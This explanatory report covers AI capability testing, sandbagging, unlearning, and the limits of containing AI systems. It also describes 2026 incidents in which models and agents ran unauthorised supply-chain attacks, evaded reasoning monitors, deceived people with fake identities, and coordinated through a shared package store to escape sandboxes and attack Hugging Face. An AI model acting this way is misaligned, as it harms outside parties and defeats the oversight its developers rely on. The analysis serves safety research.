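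The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra similarly refuses advanced cybersecurity requests that selected users are allowed to make. OpenAI rated Astra critical on its own risk scale after the model compromised a browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system in tests. Members of the public generally cannot tell whether a refusal came from training or from a filter. The difference would matter if someone stole the weights, because the filter would stay on OpenAI's machines. A trained refusal would still be in the weights, although the thief could try to train it away.

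### Why a failed test does not prove incapacity

A success shows that a system can do a task, provided it did not cheat. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A failure is much weaker evidence that a system cannot do the task, even when testers have removed every restriction they know about.

The system may have failed by chance. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 5% of them will fail 20 times in a row with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. A developer who saw 20 failures could easily conclude that the model was harmless. An attacker who ran the same model 100 times would have about a 99% chance of at least one success.

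Or the test may have drawn out too little of what the system can do. In ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, a model can pass up to 16 markers on the way to a complete attack. Mythos 5.1 passed an average of 11.80 when Anthropic let it stop early, and 12.61 when the testing software told it to keep trying each time it stopped. The model had no further training between the two measurements. AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power also changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the field appears to be advancing.

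Trained refusals can also lower a model's score. Anthropic's biology tests were prone to this, so it took several of its results from an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model without these safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused a dangerous task or did it badly. Anthropic considers the effect too small to alter its conclusions, and may well be right. Still, a developer with full access to its own model could not completely separate unwillingness from inability.

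The most troubling possibility is that a system underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would have to notice that it was being tested and have some reason to do badly, such as avoiding restrictions its developers would impose if it did well. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, states that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. It warns that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

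Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, which is some reassurance. However, the model was also among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks. In one version of a test called LinuxArena, it completed such tasks undetected 22% of the time. OpenAI similarly reports that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI got this result mainly by instructing the model to evade them, so it is not evidence that Astra does so unprompted, but it does mean that one can infer less from a monitor that finds nothing.

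These problems make it hard to argue that a system is safe because it cannot do harm. In 2024 AISI published a template for part of such an argument, applied to hacking, and in 2025 it compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. One promising check is to train the system on the task it failed. If it already had the skill, a little training should bring it out, whereas a system that lacks the skill has to learn it. The result is still ambiguous, because a capable system that lacked the skill may also learn it quickly.

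### The September 2026 simulation

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the results, which AISI published on 28 September. The model had to carry out a security test inside a simulation where some software was out of scope. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack against out-of-scope software. Such an attack reaches its victims by tampering with software they rely on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

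With the filters off, only Astra's training and instructions could stop it, and in more than a quarter of runs they did not. AISI then reworded the instructions to list the local systems Astra was allowed to attack and rule out everything else, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets on the internet. An instruction that works well for a chatbot answering single questions may be much less dependable for an agent during a long task, because the agent has more chances to misread or disregard it.

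Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. No person was there to judge the requests, which weakens the case for seeing them as a good sign.

AISI measured the 29.2% figure with OpenAI's filters switched off. These filters are among the standard safeguards that are supposed to block this behaviour, so the figure does not estimate how often the public version of Astra attacks people. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, meaning that the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial. This could have raised the figure if the model concluded that nobody would be hurt, or lowered it if the model concluded that somebody was watching. AISI says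 only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, a judgement based partly on earlier real-world incidents.

The models' rates of completed attacks are also hard to compare, because each rate is the chance that the model tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Sol's 6.3% could mean that it tried in 63% of runs and succeeded in a tenth of those, or that it tried in 7% and succeeded in nine-tenths of those. In the first case, Sol would be reckless but unskilled, and better training in hacking would make it much more dangerous. In the second, it would already be skilled but mostly restrained. AISI did find that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than either older model, so the difference is probably not due to skill alone. For GPT-5.5, we can't tell from the zero alone whether it was restrained or incapable.

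OpenAI's own testing ranked the two newer models the other way round. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the software-security company Socket quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also maintains that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall. Both sets of results can be correct if a model's restraint varies with the setting. AISI's result counts for more as evidence about safety, however, because it shows that Astra can and sometimes will do this, while a score of zero on one test does not show how it would behave in other situations. OpenAI conceded much the same on 9 September, when it updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

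### Making a model that does not know

If refusals and instructions are unreliable and filters protect only the developer's own copies, it would be better for the model not to have the dangerous knowledge. Developers can try to remove it after training, which researchers call unlearning, or keep it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. It focuses mainly on models with published weights, because nobody can recall a published model and anyone with a copy can retrain it.

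Their main example of removal after training was circuit breaking, in which developers adjust the finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text while leaving its processing of harmless text unchanged. Immediately afterwards, this worked about as well as never having taught the model the material. Earlier methods of making models resist retraining had failed within several hundred steps, often fewer, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Circuit breaking also lost its effect rapidly, even when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model further on text unrelated to biology. Companies routinely retrain models on their own documents, so a safeguard like this could disappear without anyone attacking it.

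This is probably because such methods leave most of the knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who found that retraining usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities. By the table's criteria, a model treated this way is closer to one trained to refuse than to one that lacks the ability.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge of dangerous biology out of models from the start by filtering their training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), which is small by commercial standards. Each model learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers searched the training documents for terms associated with dangerous biology, which they had drawn from 24,453 specialist documents. Their strong filter removed any document containing at least two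 of the terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Their weak filter was identical in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed suspicious documents to a small language model for a second check and removed only 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

Measuring ignorance was also difficult. O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Blind guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so a model could look knowledgeable without knowing any biology. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared 1,076 questions in which the model assesses each answer separately and cannot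 compare it with the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on these. The models showed no apparent loss of general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the relevant biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with circuit breaking withstood. Training on unrelated text did not weaken the filtering's effect. The filtered models also resisted every other kind of tampering better than the alternatives did, with one exception.

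This is the best evidence so far that developers can produce something close to real incapacity, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps of retraining is not very many. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone able to do that much could cheaply do more. They suspect that good training material would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the documents and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. No one knows how much material a real attacker would need.

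Their models were also far weaker than commercial ones and had not been trained to follow instructions. The tests covered factual questions, not the ability to carry out laboratory work. Someone else might find a stronger attack than the ones they used. They also tried teaching models false information about biology, on the theory that this would be harder to undo than a lack of knowledge, and found no convincing benefit.

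The largest gap is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions, each with a scientific summary that contained the answer, the models did well. An agent that can search the web might find such summaries itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied text, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried. They also note that a person with the same search tool could look up the information directly, so the model might not add much.

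This weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could train one model without certain knowledge and let trusted users connect it to a database containing that knowledge. The public and restricted versions would then differ in the information available to them, whereas Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in what Anthropic lets them do. A thief who stole only the weights would not get the missing knowledge, but the company would still have to restrict access to the database.

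Filtering seems to suit some dangers better than others. Filtering toxic text out of training data did not consistently make models harder to turn toxic, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Hacking may be hard to filter out because it depends heavily on knowledge of how ordinary software works, which a developer could hardly remove without ruining the model's ability to program.

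More recent work suggests that the durability may not carry over to other kinds of model, even within biology. In October 2026, AISI reported that data filtering in open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training).

### When a present inability looks like protection

People can also make the opposite mistake of relying on a system's real inability to do something as if someone had imposed a limit. AISI saw how quickly such an inability can end. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished,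 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

A company that tested Sol on a network like this could truthfully have written that the model was unable to get through. Suppose the company then saved money by not installing filters or employing staff to watch for intrusions. It would have lost its protection when it switched from Sol to Astra, even though its security policy was unchanged and nobody had approved removing a safeguard. The company might not have noticed until something went wrong, because it would have had no log of blocked attempts, which a filter can provide.

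Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important qualifications to this result. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, one of its standard defences was off, and it was smaller and tidier than most real ones. A fault in the simulated router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released model has stricter protections and requires extra vetting for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (in Turkish).

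So, as an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre pointed out, the test does not show that Astra could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But models from one developer went from succeeding in none of their attempts to succeeding in all of them. If the faulty router helped Astra, it presumably helped Sol too. AISI regards even these results as a minimum, because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might improve them. The National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

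A model can gain new skills without gaining filters for them. Developers of open-weight models, which are catching up with the leading commercial ones, cannot impose filters on copies that other people run. A developer can prepare by adding restrictions while a model still lacks the skills they guard against. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, citing its weak original ideas, its poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic was somewhat uncertain about this, so it still restricted access to the model's more advanced biological abilities.

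## Can confinement be guaranteed?

Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1's biological abilities as a precaution but did not promise that the restrictions could never fail. Several writers argue that nobody could make such a promise about a sufficiently capable system. Their arguments draw on the mathematics of computing, people's reasons for building the system at all, and the weaknesses of its guards.

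### The computability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a checker to tell these cases apart, which they write as Harm(R, D), where R is the machine's program and D is the input it receives from the world. A perfect checker would finish for every program and input, and would always answer "true" if running R on D harms people and "false" if it does not.

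Their proof that no perfect checker can exist uses Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, which is the problem of telling whether a program will finish or run for ever on a given input. Turing proved that no single procedure can do this for every program and every input.

Alfonseca and colleagues then describe a program named HaltHarm. It takes any program T, together with an input I, and does two things in order:

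1. It runs T on I.
2. It runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

HaltHarm harms people if and only if T finishes. Its second step, which causes the harm, begins once T finishes and never begins if T runs for ever. Running T is harmless in itself, because T is only a calculation with no connection to the outside world.

Suppose a perfect harm-checker exists. To find out whether T finishes on I, we could run the checker on HaltHarm, with T and I as HaltHarm's input. The checker would return "true" if T finishes and "false" if it never does. This would work for any program and input, which would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

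For example, HaltHarm's input could be a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. To determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous with this input, a checker would have to settle whether such a number exists, a question that has been open since 1742.

The proof so far covers arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any computation a computer can, that it may receive any such computation as input from the world, and that it can perform at least one harmful operation. They add that, by Henry Rice's related theorem, no procedure can always determine whether a program is superintelligent either, so people might not know when they needed the checker.

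These assumptions are reasonable, but similar ones hold for much simpler machines. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones anyway. They doubt that people could be as relaxed about a superintelligence. That doubt is sensible because of what a superintelligence might be able to do, but the theorem also applies to phones, so it isn't a reason to fear a superintelligence more.

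### What a cautious checker gives up

A perfect checker blocks every harmful program and passes every harmless one. People who mainly want safety could accept a checker that blocks everything it cannot prove harmless. The theorem allows this, but implies that any checker that always gives an answer and never passes a harmful program must also block some harmless ones.

Programmers already work under this arrangement. Many compilers, which translate code into a form that a computer can run, reject some programs that would have worked, because the compiler cannot confirm in advance that they will work. The programmer then rewrites the code until the compiler accepts it. This is a minor inconvenience because programmers can usually find another way to write what they want.

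Alfonseca and colleagues expect that guaranteeing confinement would sacrifice much more usefulness in a superintelligence than in ordinary programs. Engineers can prove that certain programs behave correctly, as they do for critical uses such as train scheduling, but only for narrow classes of program and input. A machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change has to take in the state of the world, which is not a narrow class of input. Their expectation may well be right, but it is a judgement about usefulness that the theorem does not establish. Developers might also avoid part of the problem by having an unproven machine design something simple enough to prove safe, and then checking the design.

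Most confinement doesn't depend on predicting what a program will do. The supervisor in Lampson's scheme, for example, blocks a forbidden action when the program attempts it. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same idea in their proof, where the program T is harmless because it is cut off from the world. Their theorem applies to attempts to let the useful actions through while stopping all the harmful ones, so it doesn't rule out total isolation.

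Another reply is that real computers are finite, while Turing's result concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2^n possible states. If it receives no new input, then after 2^n steps it must either have stopped or have returned to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. A checker could in principle decide whether the machine halts by running it for that long. But even 300 bits give about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has tens of billions of bits. The reply is technically correct, but it does not give an overseer a checker she could use.

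A better reason for hope is that an unsolvable general problem can have solvable cases. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, very simple machines that write the most symbols possible for their size before stopping. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. This does not prevent people from identifying those of a given size, though the work grows without limit as the machines get bigger. When they wrote, the case of machines with five internal states, whose best known example stops after 47,176,870 steps, was still unsettled. A group of mostly amateur volunteers settled it in 2024. The comparison shows that the theorem leaves the question of confinement open, but an AI system is vastly larger than a five-state machine, so it does not suggest that an answer is within reach.

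Alfonseca and colleagues concede most of this. People handle other unsolvable problems with approximate methods, and for containment they expect, at best, "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That is a much weaker claim than their title, "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained", and engineers already accept a small risk of failure in bridges and aircraft.

### The usefulness argument

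In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could make an AI harmless by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and never going near them. But they argue that such an AI would be useless and that nobody would pay to build it.

Their argument has three premises. First, a system is worth having only if its output changes the world. Second, only output that people could not have produced themselves, such as a cure for cancer, would justify building a superintelligence. Third, people cannot fully check what they could not have produced. If all three are true, anyone who acts on the output has to take it on trust, and confinement no longer protects them.

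Suppose the system may talk to only one person, whom Yudkowsky and Soares call Alice, and she builds what it describes. She takes many steps that she does not fully understand, because people would not have needed the machine if they understood them. The system then acts on the world through her. Even if Alice is not gullible and refuses every request to release the system, she could still build something that serves its goals.

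Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that developers won't seriously try to confine their systems, since a system with more access earns more money and a cautious company would lose to a reckless one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) supports their point about access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Its developers now routinely grant such access and get more done. Anthropic attributes the change partly to better safeguards and training, which have made failures less likely, but the added access has increased the damage a failure could do.

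### Answers that people can check

The third premise is the weakest, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Someone who could never find the two large primes that multiply to give a 200-digit number can check a proposed pair with one multiplication, and the check works equally well whether the pair came from a colleague or a hostile superintelligence.

Formal proofs can let people rely on an AI system's answers to some very hard questions without trusting the system. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, reports that an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about the advantage of quantum computers over ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Mathematicians can rely on the result provided that Lean is sound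 and that the statement it checked is the one they had in mind. Clark adds that people still have to make sense of such results afterwards. They may know that a theorem is true for some time before anyone understands why.

Other answers can be checked only in part. If a confined AI designs a drug, a hospital can test it on patients without understanding how it works. If 1,000 patients take the drug and none has a particular side effect, doctors can be 95% confident that the side effect occurs in fewer than about 3 patients in 1,000. But the trial would miss a harm that appears ten years later. It is reasonable to treat delayed harm from an ordinary drug as unlikely, but it is the first thing to worry about if the AI might be hostile, because the AI would have known how long the trial would last and could have timed the harm to appear afterward.

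Business strategies and government policies are worse still, since nobody can rerun the year to see whether other advice would have been better.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed a design they called an oracle, an AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous. An oracle's operators choose the questions, so they can ask only those whose answers they know how to check. They can also ask several oracles the same question and compare the answers, though agreement proves little if the oracles had the same training and would mislead people in the same way.

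An oracle that writes at length can also try to manipulate its readers. Alfonseca and colleagues note that Roman Yampolskiy proposed limiting such a system to yes-or-no answers. Each answer then carries a single bit of information, which leaves little room for persuasion. But 20 answers are enough to pick out one possibility from more than a million. An operator who extracts a machine's design through thousands of yes-or-no questions ends up with the same unchecked design as one who asked for it outright. Even one wrong answer can be disastrous if the question was whether a vaccine is safe. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) concludes more generally that limiting how much information capable agents can leak does not necessarily limit the harm they can do.

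The usefulness argument therefore holds for advice that people have to take on trust, but not for answers they can verify. A developer who accepted only proofs, factorisations and programs that provably meet a specification would get real value from an untrusted system, but give up most of what companies now sell. Today's agents send email, edit files and browse the web, and their users usually check very little of this work.

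### The gatekeeper role-plays

Even an oracle has someone in charge of it who could give it more access. If the system can persuade that person to do so, as Yudkowsky expected, its confinement is only as reliable as that person's resistance to persuasion.

Yudkowsky devised his role-plays for people who told him that nothing an AI said could make them release it. Two people chat in private for at least two hours, one as the AI and the other as its only gatekeeper. Under the rules he wrote down after the first two games, the AI's player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. The players may reveal only the outcome.

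Eliezer Yudkowsky played the first two AI-box games in 2002, agreeing to pay the gatekeeper $10 or $20 if he failed. He reports in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, that he won both. People then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he played three more games on those terms, winning one and losing two before he stopped. Gatekeepers who stood to lose thousands of dollars did better than those who stood to gain $10 or $20, but five games are too few to support much of a conclusion.

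Others have since tried the experiment. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper, and later changed the rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper let the AI out. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game that the AI lost after two hours and 20 minutes to a gatekeeper who kept consulting colleagues and citing rules. But during the game, this gatekeeper had granted the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and to live video from people's phones. The AI stayed in the box but got most of what it could have wanted outside, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict.

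The games are poor evidence. The conversations are secret, so nobody outside can examine them, and players who lost may have been less inclined to write about it. Even if the five games had been comparable, three wins would be consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The rules also favour the AI in some respects. Its player decides the result of any test, so a claimed cure for cancer counts as real within the game, and the gatekeeper cannot talk to real friends or take a real week to think. On the other hand, the AI's player is only human. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". If the reports are honest, they still refute the claim that someone firmly resolved to refuse will never give way.

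### The persuasion experiments of 2026

There is now much better evidence on persuasion, although it doesn't involve confined AIs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Each participant was randomly paired with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, or with an AI that chatted about something unrelated. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

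The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted people's agreement on average, compared with the unrelated chat, and how much further the AI shifted it.

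| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's estimated effect was larger than that of any individual debater or member of the public. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

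Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by letting 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. When the AI had to write at roughly their length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

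The likely explanation is that the AI made more factual claims. It averaged about 37 per conversation, or about 12 when it was slowed down. Across groups and versions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the claims were false. This may be the study's most worrying result for a gatekeeper who has to judge what a system tells her.

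In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence compared with the unrelated chat, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a second donation. This fading would somewhat reassure a politician worried about the next election, but it would reassure a gatekeeper less, because even brief agreement is enough if she can't reverse what she agreed to.

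These numbers do not measure the chance that a gatekeeper gives way. The participants were volunteers in a paid online study, with no duty to resist and little at stake. Moving somebody 13 points on a policy question is much easier than getting them to break a rule they work to enforce. But a real gatekeeper might talk to the same system every day for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations. They also used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer ones have since replaced.

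Their slowed-down AI suggests a practical safeguard, limiting how much a confined system can write to its gatekeeper and how fast. That would reduce its advantage over a skilled human persuader, although skilled humans also changed people's minds. Such limits would be hard to apply when the gatekeeper's job is to read the system's 200-page reports.

Confined agents can also try to influence people other than the gatekeeper. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that agents in an AISI security test invented human identities to deceive people.

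### Limits that bind any system

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater, researchers at the American think tank RAND, object to the assumption that a superintelligence could do almost anything. Any system, however intelligent, has to obey the laws of physics and the mathematics of computation and information, so they want engineers to build safeguards on those limits and to state exactly what each safeguard assumes about the attacker. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and they accept that perfect containment may never exist.

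In their main example, two people, Alice and Bob, send a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, they move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, adopt stronger encryption and finally use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message that they both hold and use only once. Without the key, the encrypted text could equally well stand for any message of that length, so AIvan cannot work out the message from it, however capable it becomes.

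Few safeguards have a lasting proof of security like the one-time pad's. Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but a clever enough attacker might find a way, and estimates of how hard the problems are can change within days. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, describes a mild case from November 2026. Anthropic published a method that would, in theory, let quantum computers solve some of the problems behind two new encryption standards faster than before. The method helps only with keys far larger than anyone uses, and is much slower than existing attacks on real keys. Nobody appears to have broken a system in use. Even so, after further warnings from the American government and industry that week, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from an older form of encryption.

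AIvan could still try to talk Alice into handing over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and may give the attacker away, and that several people can share control. An organisation could, for example, split a key so that it works only when three employees combine their parts. If a system had a 20% chance of persuading each employee, independently, it would persuade all three 0.8% of the time. If it approached all three, and half of those who resist report the attempt, the chance of at least one report would be about 78%.

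These figures depend heavily on the employees deciding independently. Three employees with the same training and manager may fall for the same argument, or one may sign because the other two already have. Yudkowsky suggested versions of his game with a committee of gatekeepers but left it to others to run them. Those versions would have been a more useful test than another game against one person.

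*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a critical reply to the RAND report, agrees that the report's strongest idea is requiring several people to act together. But it objects that humans have already beaten many of the safeguards the report recommends. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached computers in an Iranian nuclear plant that had no connection to the internet. The reply also notes that RAND is chiefly concerned with defending power grids and similar targets from a superintelligence, not with confining one. It argues that perhaps the biggest problem is putting the safeguards into practice across so many targets, which could also take years that people might not have.

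The physical and mathematical limits are real, but a working sandbox is mostly ordinary software, and ordinary software has flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester's conclusion that a standard virtual machine is not enough to hold a modern agent skilled at hacking. The virtual machine has too many parts the agent could attack, including harmless-looking ones such as the display. A simpler sandbox with fewer features would give the agent less to attack, but would also be less convenient to use.

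Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up the question after the year's breaches in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), where he says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He thinks the known incidents may be "just the tip of the iceberg". In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Green describes agents in separate sandboxes that changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared store of software. He warns that personal assistants that share email and documents could spread harmful instructions in the same way, like a computer worm.

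In Green's example, the arrangement as a whole fails, which could happen even if each sandbox worked as its designers intended. Lampson's rule that a confined program may use only what is trusted or also confined would have ruled out the shared store, but it would also rule out much of what makes a group of agents useful to an office.

### No guarantee and likely failure

If nobody can guarantee confinement, a breach is possible, but it could be anywhere from very unlikely to almost certain. Suppose a confinement system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day. The chance of at least one breach over ten years is then about 0.4%. If the daily chance is one in a thousand, the ten-year chance is about 97%.

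The computability theorem is true of both boxes, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. That requires details of each arrangement, such as how much software the system can reach, how many people would have to agree to release it, and whether anyone acts on its advice without checking it. The chance of escape may also change from day to day, because a system looking for a way out doesn't fail at random. Once it has found a flaw, it can use it every time until somebody repairs it, and a more capable successor may find flaws that the old system missed.

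A record without breaches is weaker evidence than it seems. After 1,000 days without a breach, an overseer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the daily chance of one is below about 3 in 1,000. A daily chance close to that limit would make a breach within ten years almost certain. To show with the same confidence that the daily chance is below one in a million, the overseer would need about three million days without a breach, or roughly 8,200 years. A thousand identical boxes could provide that evidence in a little over eight years, but only if the systems inside got no better at escaping in the meantime.

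## Breaches of confinement and how people responded

In 2026 AI agents at several organisations crossed limits that people had set for them, in some cases by getting into other companies' computers. Judging how much authority people had in practice requires knowing what the limit was, when an agent crossed it, who noticed, how long they took to act and whether the action worked. OpenAI's breaches dominate the record because the company has published long accounts of them, not necessarily because its confinement was worse than its competitors'.

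### The first signs at OpenAI

The best-documented case began in the part of OpenAI's network where agents train and take tests. Each agent had its own sandbox, and many were supposed to have no internet access or contact with one another. But they could install software from an internal OpenAI package store that many sandboxes shared. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe what followed.

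On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, but the attempt left a file there. Four days later another agent put a note in the store asking other agents for a file it needed. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the store became an unplanned message board. By 26 May agents were using the store to reach the internet.

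At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw some of the forbidden internet access. Green writes that the team did nothing about it. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the next security incident, in July, did not know about the board or grasp its significance.

Because of the delay, the breach was still open while a new model trained. OpenAI began training this "highly persistent" model on 11 June, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August. The new model could read what earlier ones had left in the store. OpenAI confirms that the agents behind the July attack had trained while the message board and the unintended internet access existed, and that training rewarded some of the probing OpenAI later found.

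On 26 June agents gained administrator powers over the store. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym. They found that agents were using the store as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test.

This missed chance is the hardest to excuse, because the responders knew roughly what was happening and could have stopped it, and stopping it would only have delayed a test. They misjudged how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts it among several warnings that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

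Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it went down. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began repairs, which happened to wipe the message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the end of the next day agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym gives an agent a piece of software to break into and asks it to bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that its public models have, to measure the models' full capabilities. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

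METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

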